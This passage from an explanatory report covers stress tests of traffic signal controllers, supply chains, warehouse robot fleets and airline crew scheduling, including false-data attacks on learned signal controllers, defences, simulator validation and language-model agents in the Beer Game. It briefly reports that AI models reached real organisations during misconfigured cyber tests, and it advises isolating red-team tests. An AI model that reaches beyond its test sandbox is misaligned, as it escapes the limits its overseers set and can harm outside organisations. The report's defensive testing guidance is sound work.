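Saleh and colleagues measured both. A fixed-time plan at the Cologne junction gave an average wait of 38.9 seconds, so even under the heavier attack the RL controller's wait was 30 per cent shorter. A better fixed plan might change the picture. If it brought the wait down to 15 seconds, the RL controller would still win on average unless attacks took up more than 44 per cent of the time:

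$$\frac{15 - 5.3}{27.2 - 5.3} \approx 0.44$$

An adversary can choose when to attack. A few hours of bad signal timing during an evacuation could outweigh the benefit of years of slightly shorter waits.

An adversary with wider access, who knew the whole controller and could alter every reading, raised the wait to 56.4 seconds, well above that of the fixed plan. Saleh and colleagues consider this scenario unrealistic at their junction, but it shows why a city should ask how many of a controller's inputs a single break-in would expose.

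Fixed-time signals are immune to false live data, but other cyberattacks can still affect them, even though Stern called them "bulletproof," according to the University of Minnesota. Engineers calculate fixed plans from traffic counts, and *Vulnerability of Fixed-Time Control of Signalized Intersections to Cyber-Tampering* (2016) examines what happens when an adversary tampers with those counts. A fixed plan also would not have helped in Los Angeles, where the attackers allegedly changed the signal timings directly.

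### Defences and their price

Stern proposes comparing counts between junctions as a defence. If 12 cars leave one junction and the next reports 30 arriving, 18 are unexplained. They may be false or may have come out of a car park in between. Stern and Kiani did not simulate this check.

Cross-checking can make delays worse. *Detection of malicious data in vehicular ad-hoc networks for traffic signal control applications* (2017) reports simulations in which one detection method caused more delay than no detection at one traffic level, though it reduced delay at the others. Another method reduced delay at every level tested. A likely reason for the added delay is that strict checks also discard data from real cars, which then wait at a signal that doesn't account for them.

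A city can also try to repair corrupted sensor readings before they reach the controller. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MDRC*, trained a model to reconstruct the true state of traffic from such readings. On seven simulated networks based on real cities, the model cut average travel time by 6.77 per cent under attack and 12.75 per cent when sensors failed. The processing took about 38 milliseconds of each one-second cycle. In a nine-hour run with roadside sensors and a commercial signal controller, a decision was available in 99.79 per cent of 32,389 cycles, or all but about 68.

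The repair takes little computing time, but it relies on a separate detector to identify attacks. Li and colleagues skipped detection in their attack experiments and applied the model directly to corrupted data, so their figures leave out the harm from missed attacks and false alarms.

Reverting to a fixed plan keeps the false data from affecting the signals, but at the Cologne junction it would have raised the average wait from 27.2 seconds to 38.9, doing more harm than the attack. Reverting makes more sense where the fixed plan is good or the adversary has wide access. If the switch is automatic, an adversary can also impose the slower plan just by setting off the alarm. The red team should therefore attack again after the city installs a defence, this time knowing how the defence works.

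A simpler safeguard is the maximum green time that actuated controllers already have. Stern and Kiani note that engineers can calculate bounds on how badly an actuated controller performs with poor data, but have no such guarantee for RL. An ordinary program outside the neural network could enforce a maximum green time on an RL controller, though this would waste some green time whenever demand really is one-sided. None of these studies measured how much harm the limit would prevent.

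### Exercises with human operators

None of these experiments included the people who would have to respond. In a tabletop exercise, staff talk through their decisions while an organiser reveals events one at a time. In a fuller exercise, they work at their usual screens with simulated data. North American power companies do this every two years in GridEx, a large exercise in which staff respond to simulated cyber and physical attacks.

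A software test can measure how quickly a detector raises an alarm, but not whether the operator on duty believes it or knows who may order a switch to fixed plans. The San Francisco blackout was an accident, but it exposed a weakness of this kind when Waymo's hotline for first responders was overloaded. A simulation of cars and signals would not have included the hotline, but an exercise that required dispatchers to get twenty cars moved at once might have revealed the problem beforehand.

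Exercises can also supply realistic numbers for a model. Laszka and colleagues point out that an attacker may lock operators out of the signals, so that crews have to visit them. If 40 junctions need half an hour each, including the drive, four crews take five hours. An exercise may show that only two crews are available at night, which doubles both the time and the second term of the harm formula.

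Ukkusuri and colleagues suggest adapting their scenarios for tabletop exercises but report no such exercises. A single exercise tests one group of people once, and they know that something is about to go wrong. It can reveal a missing phone number or an unclear chain of command, but people probably respond faster in an exercise than they would on an ordinary night.

### Keeping the attack inside the test

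A red-team test can cause harm if its inputs reach a live system. In 2026, AI developers disclosed that their models had reached real organisations during misconfigured cyber tests.

Engineers should run the attack on a copy of the signal network that has no connection to the street and uses passwords that real controllers reject, unless they are deliberately introducing faults into a live system under separate safeguards. The copy should stay isolated even if someone gets a setting wrong or the adversary tries to leave the test. Before the test begins, someone outside the red team should try to reach a live controller from inside the copy. If the attempt succeeds, the test should not start.

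## Stress tests of warehouses, crew scheduling and supply chains

Cascades also occur in factories, warehouses and airlines, where they disrupt the movement of parts, robots and crews instead of cars. In 2011, floods in Thailand hit a company that supplied one of Ford's suppliers, and Ford had to stop making one of its most profitable product lines worldwide.

### Time to recover and time to survive

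In 2012 David Simchi-Levi, a supply-chain researcher at MIT, proposed a stress test that compares a site's time to recover with its time to survive. Time to recover is how long the site takes to return to full working order after a disruption. Time to survive is the longest the rest of the supply chain can keep meeting demand without it. If a factory is out for six weeks and the rest of the chain can meet demand for four, the company loses two weeks of output.

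Suppose the factory makes a part for 1,000 cars a week, and the company has 4,000 of these parts in stock. Another supplier may be able to make some as well. The number of cars lost is

$$L = \max\big(0,\;(d - c)\,T - s\big)$$

where $d$ is weekly demand, $c$ is the other supplier's weekly output, $T$ is the time to recover in weeks and $s$ is the stock. Without another supplier, the company loses 2,000 cars. If another supplier can make 200 parts a week, it loses 800, and at 400 a week it loses none.

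In a real company, many products share parts and plants, so a computer has to do the calculation. The program takes each site in turn, sets its output to zero for its time to recover, and rearranges stock and production elsewhere to make the loss as small as possible. The scarcest part limits production, so a plant with pistons for 1,000 engines and bolts for 600 can build only 600 engines. Losing a supplier of bolts can therefore cause as large a loss as losing a supplier of pistons.

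### The test at Ford

*Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain* describes how Ford used the method in a three-year project with MIT. Of the 4,534 sites in one analysis, 2,773 could fail without reducing Ford's vehicle production, while 408 had a very high impact. The impact of losing a site was not correlated with how much Ford spent there. One hidden risk was a cheap sensor that Ford's buyers had given little attention. For the sites that Ford newly classified as high-impact, a two-week stoppage would cost between several hundred thousand dollars and $2.5 billion in revenue. Ford had also been monitoring more than 400 sites whose loss would have little effect.

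These figures are approximate. The paper uses masked versions of Ford's data, and it mentions 2,600 sites with some impact, whereas the counts above imply 1,761.

The method's main advantage is that Ford did not have to estimate the probability of a fire or a flood first. The loss from a six-week plant closure is the same whatever the cause. Ford's managers estimated that a traditional risk analysis of their more than 4,000 direct supplier sites would take two or three years and be obsolete by the end. Ford still needs some idea of probability when it decides which of the 408 sites justify spending on extra stock.

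The main limit of Ford's test is that it removed one site at a time. If two suppliers can each replace the other, the loss of either appears harmless, even if both are on the same flood plain. The model can remove several sites together, but testing every pair of the 4,534 sites would mean more than ten million scenarios. It is more practical to group sites that share a river valley or a port and treat the loss of each group as one scenario. Even then, a backup supplier may have no spare capacity, because other carmakers hit by the same flood will also need it.

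The model also assumes that the company responds perfectly. Suppose a shortage leaves parts for only 1,000 cars when customers want 1,000 each of two types, one earning $3,000 per car and the other $1,000. The program gives every part to the more profitable type and calculates a loss of $1 million. Managers who split the parts evenly would lose $2 million.

### Why more robots can deliver less

In many warehouses, robots carry shelves or parcels across a floor that software divides into cells, with room for one robot in each. A central planner gives every robot a route and, when the robot arrives, a new destination. Deadlock occurs when robots wait for one another in a closed loop, so none can move. For example, two robots might meet head-on in an aisle one cell wide and be unable to back out because other robots have pulled in behind them.

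Congestion can reduce deliveries long before a deadlock. If 100 robots each make 20 deliveries an hour, the total is 2,000 an hour. If 150 robots get in one another's way and each make only 12, the total falls to 1,800.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding to More Realistic Settings*, found this effect in simulations for a robot-planning contest, which they won. On a map from a video game, the fleet completed the most trips when only 2,500 of its 4,000 robots were active, even though all 4,000 filled only about 9 per cent of the map. The team disabled some robots in three of the ten contest problems, where leaving them all active would have cut throughput by 16 to 52 per cent. None of these three problems used a warehouse map. On the contest's warehouse map, the team kept all 8,000 robots running and used traffic guidance to reduce severe congestion.

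More planning sometimes made congestion worse. In four of the problems, without traffic guidance, a planner that refined the robots' routes achieved lower throughput than the simple rule it started from. The planner improved the next few steps of each route but ignored jams further ahead, like a signal controller that releases vehicles into a nearly full street.

To find the best fleet size, a tester has to change the number of robots and keep everything else the same. *Policy Search in Code Space for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2026) reports 9.5 to 17 orders per robot per hour in seven warehouse layouts with 8 to 65 robots, but the layouts differ, so these figures don't show the effect of adding robots. When *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation* (2026) increased the density of robots on a map named after the automation company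 Symbotic, a strong conventional planner performed significantly worse.

### When one robot stops

Real robots fall behind the planned schedule, so the software must keep them from colliding when they do. *Analyzing Planner Design Trade-offs for MAPF under ADG-based Realistic Execution* (2025) describes a common solution, the action dependency graph. The graph lists each robot's actions in order and adds a link wherever two robots use the same cell, so that the second robot enters only after the first has left.

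These links prevent collisions but pass delays from one robot to the next. Suppose robot A is due to clear a crossing two seconds before robot B enters it, and B is due to clear another crossing five seconds before robot C arrives. If A stops for 30 seconds, B runs 28 seconds late and C runs 23 seconds late. Each gap absorbs part of the delay, so on a quiet floor the delay soon disappears. A crowded floor has shorter gaps and more robots waiting behind each delayed robot. If A has broken down, B and C wait until someone removes it or the planner finds a way around it.

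A planner can leave longer gaps between robots, so that none collide as long as no robot falls more than a set number of steps behind. It can also change which robot goes first. *A Feedback Scheme to Reorder a Multi-Agent Execution Schedule* (2020) tested reordering on simulated fleets of 30 to 70 vehicles. In each run, a random fifth of the vehicles stopped for 1 to 25 time steps, and the researchers tried 100 random sets of starting points and destinations for each combination of fleet size and delay. But every vehicle eventually started again, and a random choice will seldom pick the one vehicle that blocks the only route to a packing station. A harsher test would stop a vehicle permanently in the busiest aisle.

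Simulators are becoming more realistic. *Lifelong Scalable Multi-Agent Realistic Testbed and A Comprehensive Study on Design Choices* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents one that includes delayed messages, uncertain travel times and a planner that sometimes fails to find a plan. Most earlier studies simulated robots that move from cell to cell in perfect step, and Yan and colleagues warn that this simplification could systematically overestimate performance. Most of the evidence still comes from simulation, although *A Holistic Architecture for Monitoring and Optimization of Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2025) describes a fleet of real robots built to check such methods.

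It is important to simulate what happens when a plan fails, because the fallback can also cause a jam. Some fallback rules resolve conflicts only by making robots wait, and Yan and colleagues point out that too many robots may then wait indefinitely. Robotaxi fleets have the same problem.

Results here also depend on the definition of failure. *Lifelong LaCAM with Local Guidance for Lifelong MAPF* (2026), which simulates up to 10,000 robots, counts a run as failed once more than half the robots have stopped moving. A run with 400 of 1,000 robots stuck around a packing station would not count as failed.

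### Amazon's DeepFleet

Amazon Robotics used data from hundreds of thousands of warehouse robots to train *DeepFleet* (2025), a set of four models that predict how a fleet will move. It tested them on seven days of data from seven warehouse floors that it had left out of training. The models predicted the robots' movements for 60 seconds at a time.

One measure was the share of travel time that robots lose by getting in one another's way. A trip that takes 100 seconds but would take 80 on an empty floor loses 20 per cent. The most accurate model's error was 3.4 per cent of the true value, so it would estimate a true loss of 20 per cent as about 19.3 or 20.7 per cent. The least accurate model's error was 187 per cent.

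The best result is impressive, but it measures prediction rather than control. Amazon Robotics presents rerouting robots and rescheduling their work as applications to build on the models. A 60-second forecast is too short to show a jam forming over 20 minutes. The models were also trained on data from warehouse floors run by existing software, so their predictions may become less accurate once a new controller acts on them. Before giving such a model control, testers could stop a robot in a busy aisle and check whether the model predicts how far the delay spreads.

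### Southwest Airlines in December 2022

Southwest Airlines cancelled 16,900 flights over 11 days after a winter storm in late December 2022, stranding more than two million passengers, according to the aviation news site ch-aviation. Southwest blamed record cold, blizzards and power outages, Fortune (2023) reports. The storm can't be the whole explanation, because it disrupted airlines across the country and the others recovered, as WPR notes.

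The official findings do not establish what went wrong with the crews. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Consent Order* (2025), which amends a 2023 settlement, confirms a $140 million penalty against Southwest for failures in refunds, flight notifications and customer service. According to Travel Weekly's *DOT fines Southwest a record $140 million for operational meltdown*, the department closed a separate investigation into the airline's holiday schedule as part of the settlement.

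The usual explanation, from the airline's managers and its pilots' union, is that the scheduling system lost track of where pilots and flight attendants were as cancellations piled up. Staff had to match crews to planes by hand, and new cancellations made their work obsolete before they could finish it. The system used conventional optimisation, not machine learning.

Such a backlog can keep growing after the weather clears. Suppose staff can repair 100 crew assignments an hour, and every ten broken assignments cause two more to break each hour, because a missing pilot delays the next flight and its crew. With 400 broken assignments, 80 more break each hour, so the backlog shrinks by 20. With 600, another 120 break each hour, and the backlog grows by 20. The tipping point is

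$$B^{*} = \frac{R}{g} = \frac{100}{0.2} = 500$$

where $R$ is the number of repairs per hour and $g$ is the number of new failures per hour that each broken assignment causes. Below 500 the airline recovers by itself. Above 500 it has to cancel flights deliberately, so that fewer crews depend on one another, until the staff catch up.

A test that cancels one flight or closes one airport would probably have missed this, because the backlog would have stayed below the tipping point. To find it, testers would cancel flights at many airports at once, introduce errors into some crew records, and keep adding cancellations while the software and schedulers work. They would then end the simulated storm and check whether the backlog shrinks. Repeating the test with larger storms would show how much disruption the airline can absorb.

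Schedule quality would be a misleading measure in such a test, because a schedule that takes an hour to compute may suit where the crews were an hour ago but not where they are now. The test should also include the telephone lines and the people who answer them. Travel Weekly reports that the disruption overwhelmed Southwest's customer-service staff and automated messages, much as the San Francisco blackout overwhelmed Waymo's hotline.

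Southwest has since spent more than $112.4 million on its operations centre, including software that helps aircraft and crews get back on schedule. In the first nine months of 2025, it ranked third among the ten largest US airlines for both punctuality and the share of flights completed, up from sixth and eighth respectively in 2022. The U.S. Department of Transportation credits the investment for the improvement. The rankings are good evidence that the airline runs better in ordinary conditions, but much weaker evidence that it could cope with another storm of that size.

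### How orders swing along a supply chain

A small change in what customers buy can cause much larger changes in the orders that reach a factory. This is called the bullwhip effect. The Beer Game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s, demonstrates it with a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, the first three decide how much to order from the next company up the chain, and the factory decides how much to make. Deliveries typically take two weeks, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

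In a simplified version, each company keeps three weeks' worth of its latest demand in stock or on order, and orders travel up the chain at once. Customers who used to buy 4 crates a week now buy 5. The retailer orders 8 crates, 5 to replace those it sold and 3 to raise its stock. The wholesaler sees demand double from 4 to 8 and orders 20. The distributor then orders 68, and the factory starts making 260. A week later, customers buy 5 crates again, so the retailer orders 5. The wholesaler now has too much stock on the way and orders nothing.

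In experiments published in 2006, Croson and Donohue found that sharing information about stock reduces these swings but does not eliminate them. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) set out to repeat those experiments with language models in place of people.

### Language models in the Beer Game

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) had a language model play each of the four roles. They compared its costs for stock and late deliveries with those of more than 100 students playing in teams. Costs under the best set-up were up to 80 per cent lower than those of the student teams. The table shows the results of 30 identical runs without extra help and, in the last row, after further training. Variation is the standard deviation as a share of the average.

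| Model | Average cost | Highest cost | Variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B after training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

GPT-5 mini's costs were on average a third lower than the students', but its worst run cost more than an average student team's. The reported percentages imply that an average student team's cost was between 5,900 and 6,900. A company runs its supply chain only once, so it could get the worst run.

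The agents did amplify swings along the chain. Long and colleagues ran Qwen-3 4B 30 times with the same customer demand and compared each week's orders across the runs. The retailer's orders hardly differed from run to run, but the differences were larger for the wholesaler and largest for the distributor and the factory, and they grew over time. The same pattern appeared when customers bought exactly 4 units every week, so the agents can create swings without any change in demand.

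Long and colleagues therefore split the variance of an order $q$ into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(q) = \mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}[q \mid D]\big) + \mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}(q \mid D)\big]$$

where $D$ is the history of customer demand. The first part comes from changes in demand, and the second from the agents themselves. Suppose demand is equally likely to be steady or rising, and the factory's average order is 10 in one case and 14 in the other. The first part is then 4. If orders also vary between identical runs with a variance of 9, the total is 13, and steadier customers could remove only 4 of it.

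Asking the model for each order 10 or 100 times and using the most common answer did not help. Long and colleagues conclude that the model follows a poor ordering rule that overreacts to backlogs and neglects goods already on their way. But a poor rule alone would produce the same bad orders every time, so some randomness must remain in the most common answers, which the overreaction then magnifies.

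Telling every agent what customers had bought that week cut costs by 7 to 38 per cent, depending on the model. But the more advanced models did worse when the agents also received a five-week history and an analysis of it than when they received the current figure alone.

Further training with reinforcement learning on simulated demand reduced Qwen-3 4B's average cost by 40 per cent when one model learned from all four roles. Training a separate model for each role gave worse results than no further training. Long and colleagues attribute this to the lack of information about costs across the whole chain. However, their best shared model also learned from each company's own costs, so the benefit may have come from combining the experience of all four roles.

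A spending limit is simpler because it requires no training. Limiting the agents' spending to twice total customer demand cut Qwen-3 4B's average cost by 22 per cent and its highest cost by 45 per cent. The limit is hard to choose because one that stops a panic order can also stop a justified one when demand surges.

All four companies kept working throughout these experiments. A useful next test would close one of them for six weeks, as in the example of the car factory, and observe what the agents order. Stock that normally lasts four weeks lasts only two if the agents respond to the shortage by doubling their orders. Whoever ordered first would hold the goods, and everyone else would run out two weeks before the calculated time to survive.

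## How far a simulation can be trusted

Most of the stress tests described so far ran in simulators. If a simulator is wrong, a test can miss a collapse that would happen on real streets, or lead a city to spend money preventing a collapse that was never going to happen.

### Verification, calibration and validation

Verification checks whether a simulator solves its equations correctly. Calibration adjusts the simulator's parameters, such as the gap drivers leave to the car ahead, until the output fits data from a real place. Validation compares the simulator's predictions with data not used for calibration.

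A simulator can pass the first check and still predict real traffic poorly. *LightSim* (2026), a simulator for research on traffic signals, divides roads into cells and moves traffic between them according to a simple theory. In this theory, the flow of cars rises steadily with the density of traffic until the road reaches capacity, then falls steadily until traffic stands still. A graph of flow against density forms a triangle, and LightSim's output matches it perfectly. This is good evidence that the program works as designed, but real drivers may not behave as the theory assumes.

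Comparing two simulators is not validation either. On a grid of 16 junctions, controllers that respond to traffic ranked above fixed-time control in both LightSim and SUMO. But the best controller got about 3 per cent more cars through than the worst in SUMO and about 12 per cent more in LightSim. The shared ranking helps a researcher decide which controller to study further, but a city deciding whether a controller is worth its price needs to know how large the advantage is, and the simulators differ on that by a factor of four.

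Verification should also look for shortcuts in the software. If a car has been stuck for five minutes, SUMO by default moves it further along its route, which keeps the simulation from locking up. In a test for gridlock, the tester has to turn this setting off, or the program will quietly clear the jams.

Many studies of signal control do not validate their simulations. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) is unusually open about this limitation. Two parts of its set-up come from real-world sources, but several parameters are simulator defaults that nobody checked against field measurements. Validation would require comparing simulated queues, delays and discharge rates with those at the real junction, but the researchers had only total traffic volumes, and they would have needed the traffic authority's approval to measure more.

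### Why a model of normal traffic can fail in a crisis

In *Sim2Signal*, Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) calibrated two simulators, CityFlow and SUMO, so that a trained controller gave similar travel times in both. At one junction in Hangzhou, the averages were 113.8 and 114.1 seconds. They also ran a fixed-time plan there, which the calibration had not covered. With that plan, the average travel time was 277 seconds in SUMO and about 552 in CityFlow.

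Al Rafi and colleagues attribute such differences to the simulators' disagreement under congestion. The first comparison alone would have given good reason to trust either model, yet at least one of them must be badly wrong about heavy traffic.

In a crisis, drivers also behave in ways that they normally don't. Some take another route, some abandon the trip, and some ignore the rules, for instance by driving straight across a dark junction. Consider again the 150-metre road that holds 40 cars, with 900 cars an hour arriving and 600 getting out. If a share $s$ of the arriving drivers turns away, the time in minutes until the road is full is

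$$t = \frac{60 \times 40}{900(1-s) - 600}$$

The road fills in 8 minutes if no drivers turn away and in 20 minutes if a fifth of them do. If a third turn away, it never fills. Data from normal days cannot show how many will turn away, because drivers have no reason to on those days. Collecting more such data improves the model's fit but not this prediction. Drivers who turn away also end up on other streets, so a model that ignores them overestimates congestion on this road and underestimates it on nearby streets.

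Crises are rare and each one is different, so modellers often have to borrow values from elsewhere. In T-REX, for example, Nguyen and colleagues use American road-design guidelines to calculate where drivers start braking for a blockage. The guidelines assume a reaction time of 2.5 seconds and a fixed rate of deceleration, which gives about 63 metres at 50 km/h. This is a sensible guess, but it is a design value, not a measurement of drivers passing a crash.

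### Four gaps between the simulator and the street

Al Rafi and colleagues built their benchmark to measure how much harm each kind of mismatch does. They trained controllers in CityFlow, then ran them in an altered version of SUMO that stood in for the real world. The benchmark has ten networks of 1 to 16 signals, based on places in the United States, Germany and China. Its two RL controllers are DQN, which learns the value of each choice of phase, and PressLight, which learns to reduce pressure, as MPLight does.

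Each of the 33 settings introduces one kind of mismatch. Al Rafi and colleagues first ran the controllers with no correction, then tried 18 methods for reducing the harm, applying each to the kinds of mismatch it suited.

| Gap | What changes after training | Settings | Effect of the corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Noisy readings, failed detectors, detectors that cover only a short stretch of road | 16 | Unreliable; estimating the true readings did best overall |
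| Action: delay | The chosen phase starts 20 to 60 seconds late | 4 | Predicting the traffic at the moment the phase starts removed most of the harm |
| Action: phase rules | The signal refuses some changes of phase | 5 | All methods helped, especially when the controller chose only from permitted phases |
| Transition | Cars accelerate, brake and follow one another differently, as in snow | 4 | Unreliable; four of five methods helped about equally and one barely at all |
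| Reward | The city's goals differ from those used in training, for example by including emissions | 4 | Only estimating the city's goals helped |

Delay in carrying out the controller's orders did the most harm. If a controller detects 12 cars waiting to the north and orders a green light that starts 40 seconds later, earlier orders that have yet to take effect may clear those cars first, leaving the new green light with no cars to serve. The best methods predict the traffic at the time the order will take effect and choose a signal phase to suit it. They worked well even though they assumed a delay of 20 seconds and the true delay was up to 60. Training a controller with the delay but without this prediction helped much less.

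The ranking of the gaps depends on the settings. Al Rafi and colleagues based their delays on signals that display a countdown before changing. Delay would probably have much less effect on a signal that responds within a few seconds, so a city should measure its own delay before treating it as the main problem.

Corrections sometimes made travel times longer. At a junction in Ingolstadt where each detector had a 50 per cent chance of failing, the average travel time was 38 seconds under the uncorrected DQN controller and 116 seconds under the best of the six correction methods. A controller trained to handle bad data may lose performance unnecessarily, especially where traffic is light.

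The one method that helped with the reward gap had an advantage over the other two. It keeps the original controller as a candidate and switches only if another scores better, so it cannot end up worse than that controller.

Designing the scores was also difficult. Al Rafi and colleagues first measured fairness partly by the difference in how many cars the junction served from each approach road. A gridlocked junction scored well because it served no cars from any road, so they had to add a penalty for waiting time. A stress test with a similar score could rate a complete system failure as a success.

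Performance usually fell by a similar amount under the two controllers. With the best correction for each case, the remaining increases in travel time were within a factor of two of each other in 76 per cent of cases. But results in single cases could differ widely. At a junction in Bullhead City, Arizona, with a 70 per cent chance of detector failure, 53 cars an hour got through under uncorrected DQN and 1,265 under PressLight.

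### When detectors fail

Detectors often fail without anyone attacking them. Al Rafi and colleagues cite a seven-month study of 2,263 motorway detectors in which a quarter reported no data at all and the rest were missing 29 per cent of their measurements on average. If each detector independently has a one in four chance of reporting no data, all ten detectors at a junction would be working only about 6 per cent of the time.

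In the benchmark, a failed detector reports an empty lane for the whole hour. The table shows the results at one junction in Tempe, Arizona, without any correction. The percentages are each detector's chance of failing, so the share that actually failed may differ.

| Chance of failure | PressLight: travel time (s) | PressLight: cars served | PressLight: reported queue | DQN: travel time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
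| 5% | 172 | 1,816 | 14 | 154 |
| 20% | 169 | 1,816 | 12 | 154 |
| 50% | 236 | 1,759 | 30 | 155 |
| 70% | 425 | 1,568 | 12 | 370 |

Trips averaged 198 seconds under a fixed-time plan however many detectors failed, because the plan does not use them. PressLight was therefore better when few detectors failed, but much worse when many did. Nguyen and colleagues mention an earlier RL system that switches to a fixed cycle when the quality of its data drops. At Tempe, switching needlessly would add 26 seconds to the average trip, while failing to switch in the worst case would add 227. If those were the only two possibilities, switching would reduce the expected trip time once the chance of the worst case exceeded about 10 per cent.

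Which detectors fail can matter more than how many fail. On a network of three junctions in Cologne, travel time under the signal controller PressLight was 448 seconds when detectors had a 5 per cent chance of failure and 106 seconds when they had a 20 per cent chance. Al Rafi and colleagues used only one random seed, so each figure reflects one set of failed detectors. To find out how dangerous a 5 per cent failure rate is, a tester would have to repeat the run with many different sets.

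Working detectors can do more harm than failed ones if the controller was trained on better data than they provide. At Tempe, travel time under DQN was 900 seconds when the detectors covered only the last 10 metres before the stop line. Wire loops in the road typically cover between a few metres and about 35. This mismatch is easier to fix, because a city knows before training what kind of detectors it has. Travel time at the same junction was about 160 seconds under controllers trained on randomly altered readings, including short detection zones.

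### A queue count that fell as traffic got worse

When the chance of failure rose from 5 to 70 per cent, PressLight's reported queue at Tempe fell from 14 cars to 12, although its travel time more than doubled and the roads became about twice as full. The average number of cars on the road is roughly the number that travel in the hour multiplied by their travel time in seconds, divided by 3,600. This gives just under 90 cars at 5 per cent and at least 185 at 70 per cent, leaving out the cars that never reached their destinations.

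The most likely explanation is that the queue count comes from the same failed detectors that mislead the controller. Two other results support this. At the Bullhead City junction, DQN's travel time and the number of cars served were identical at 50 and 70 per cent, but the reported queue fell from 251 to 163. The identical figures suggest that the cars moved in the same way in both cases. In the tests with noisy readings at Tempe, one corrected controller served the same number of cars at the lowest and highest noise levels, and its travel time rose only from 158 to 160 seconds, but its reported queue rose from 29 to 159.

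Al Rafi and colleagues do not mention this problem, and confirming it would require their code. It does not affect their main results, which use travel time. It would be serious in a control room, where an operator watching the queue count would see an improvement at Tempe and leave the failing controller running. A monitor therefore needs at least one measurement that doesn't come from the controller's detectors, such as travel times from phones or buses.

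### What a second simulator can show

Because Al Rafi and colleagues used a simulator as the "real" world, they could change one thing, keep the streets and the demand the same, and attribute the added harm to that change. On a real street, a detector might fail on a rainy day with heavy traffic, and nobody could separate the effects.

Even this attribution is less reliable when the effect is small. At a junction in Cologne, travel time under DQN was 42 seconds in CityFlow and 55 in SUMO before any mismatch was added, and 56 in SUMO with slightly noisy detectors. Al Rafi and colleagues report the whole increase of about 14 seconds as the gap, but nearly all of it is the ordinary difference between the two simulators. Their larger gaps, of hundreds or thousands of seconds, are too big to be explained this way.

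The benchmark also cannot detect a mistake that both simulators share. Neither run includes pedestrians or lane closures, and only one kind of gap occurs at a time. SUMO turns would-be crashes into emergency stops, so a bad timing plan never causes a collision that blocks the junction. The results show that a controller can fail after a modest change in its surroundings, but not how it would perform in Tempe.

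The corrections may work less well in practice than these results suggest. Several methods used up to 100 simulated hours in the "real" world, equivalent to nearly five months of weekday rush hours at one hour a day. Except for the reward-gap corrections, the reported figures also come from each method's five best checks in that world, whereas a city cannot try dozens of versions of a controller on its residents and keep only the best five results.

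### Hardware in the loop

Connecting a real controller to the simulator mainly closes the action gap. The hardware applies its own minimum greens, clearance times and delays, so the test shows what happens when the controller rejects or delays a command. The detector signals are still artificial and the cars still follow the simulator's rules, so the observation and transition gaps remain.

A real controller runs in real time, so testing it on an hour of simulated traffic takes an hour. The 2,000-run search that takes 33 hours in software would take 83 days on one set of hardware. Testers can instead search in software and then replay the worst failures on the hardware. If a failure disappears in the replay, the simulator's simplified signals may have caused it. Failures that remain deserve more attention, though the way the simulator models drivers could still be the cause.

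### Joining traffic, power and communication models

A traffic simulator on its own does not model the power supply. To test a blackout, someone has to switch off the simulated signals by hand and tell every car to treat them as four-way stops. The simulation would then show slower traffic but no robotaxis stuck waiting for remote assistants, because it does not model the assistants or how they could become overloaded. In the San Francisco blackout, that overload was probably the main link between the dark signals and the stranded cars.

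Co-simulation joins separate models and makes them exchange information at each time step. For a blackout, one step might work like this:

1. The power model calculates which streets have electricity and passes a list of dark signals to the traffic model.
2. The traffic model moves the cars and passes on the requests from robotaxis that have stopped to ask for confirmation.
3. The communication model calculates which requests get through, given which mobile masts still have power.
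4. A model of the assistance centre answers as many requests as the staff can handle. At the next step, the traffic model lets those cars go and keeps the others standing in the road.

The stopped cars lengthen the queues and hold up other robotaxis, so the loop can reproduce a cascade that no single model contains. Testers could also use the loop to compare competing explanations for the San Francisco stoppages.

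The time step has to be short compared with the fastest interaction. The 150-metre road holds 40 cars and gains five a minute, so if the models exchange information only every five minutes, 25 cars can join the road before any other model includes them.

Each link also needs its own data. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the blackout. If they had requested confirmation at 5% of them, they would have sent about 350 requests, compared with about 3,500 at 50%. A co-simulation with excellent models of traffic and power could still miss the cascade if its designers guessed that percentage wrongly.

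Some research on cascades models only one kind of network. A project at PNNL, a US national laboratory, is motivated by cascading failures in power, transport and airline networks, but it tests AI methods only on a SUMO model of motorways around Seattle. The methods use variable speed limits and rerouting to reduce delays after accidents. The model is reasonable for comparing algorithms, but because it covers only roads, it cannot show how a power failure causes traffic jams.

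### Forecasts and field results

The strongest validation would be to publish a simulator's forecast, install the controller and compare the forecast with the measured results. Published trials of this kind seem to be rare for learned signal controllers. The Beijing and Tees Valley figures describe changes after a new system was in use, without a forecast to compare them with. If a simulator predicts a 40 per cent rise in average speed and the actual rise is 21 per cent, the controller may be a success even though the forecast was poor.

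A useful forecast covers more than the average. Suppose engineers predict an average delay of 50 to 60 seconds at a junction and a longest queue of 100 metres on the exit road. If the average delay turns out to be 55 seconds but the queue reaches 150 metres, the model predicted the delay correctly but underestimated the risk to the next junction.

Cities can also test a model on past disruptions, such as roadworks, a football match or a small power cut. Modellers would receive only the information available at the start and predict what followed. They should choose the events before seeing the model's results, since otherwise they may keep only the ones it predicted correctly.

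### Making the case for a simulation

A simulation can be adequate for one purpose but not another, so an argument for its credibility has to start with the purpose. LightSim's agreement with SUMO supports using LightSim to rank controllers on that grid. It does not support estimates of how much time drivers would save, much less how often the network would gridlock.

The purpose also determines how much error is acceptable. Suppose a city wants to show that a seven-minute blockage will not cause spillback on the 150-metre road. The model predicts a queue of 35 cars, and the road holds 40. If 4 per cent fewer cars get out than assumed, the queue reaches about 38. If 4 per cent more arrive, it reaches about 39. If both happen, it reaches 42 and blocks the junction. The city can make its claim only if it knows both rates to better than 4 per cent, or has evidence that the two errors will not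 both lengthen the queue.

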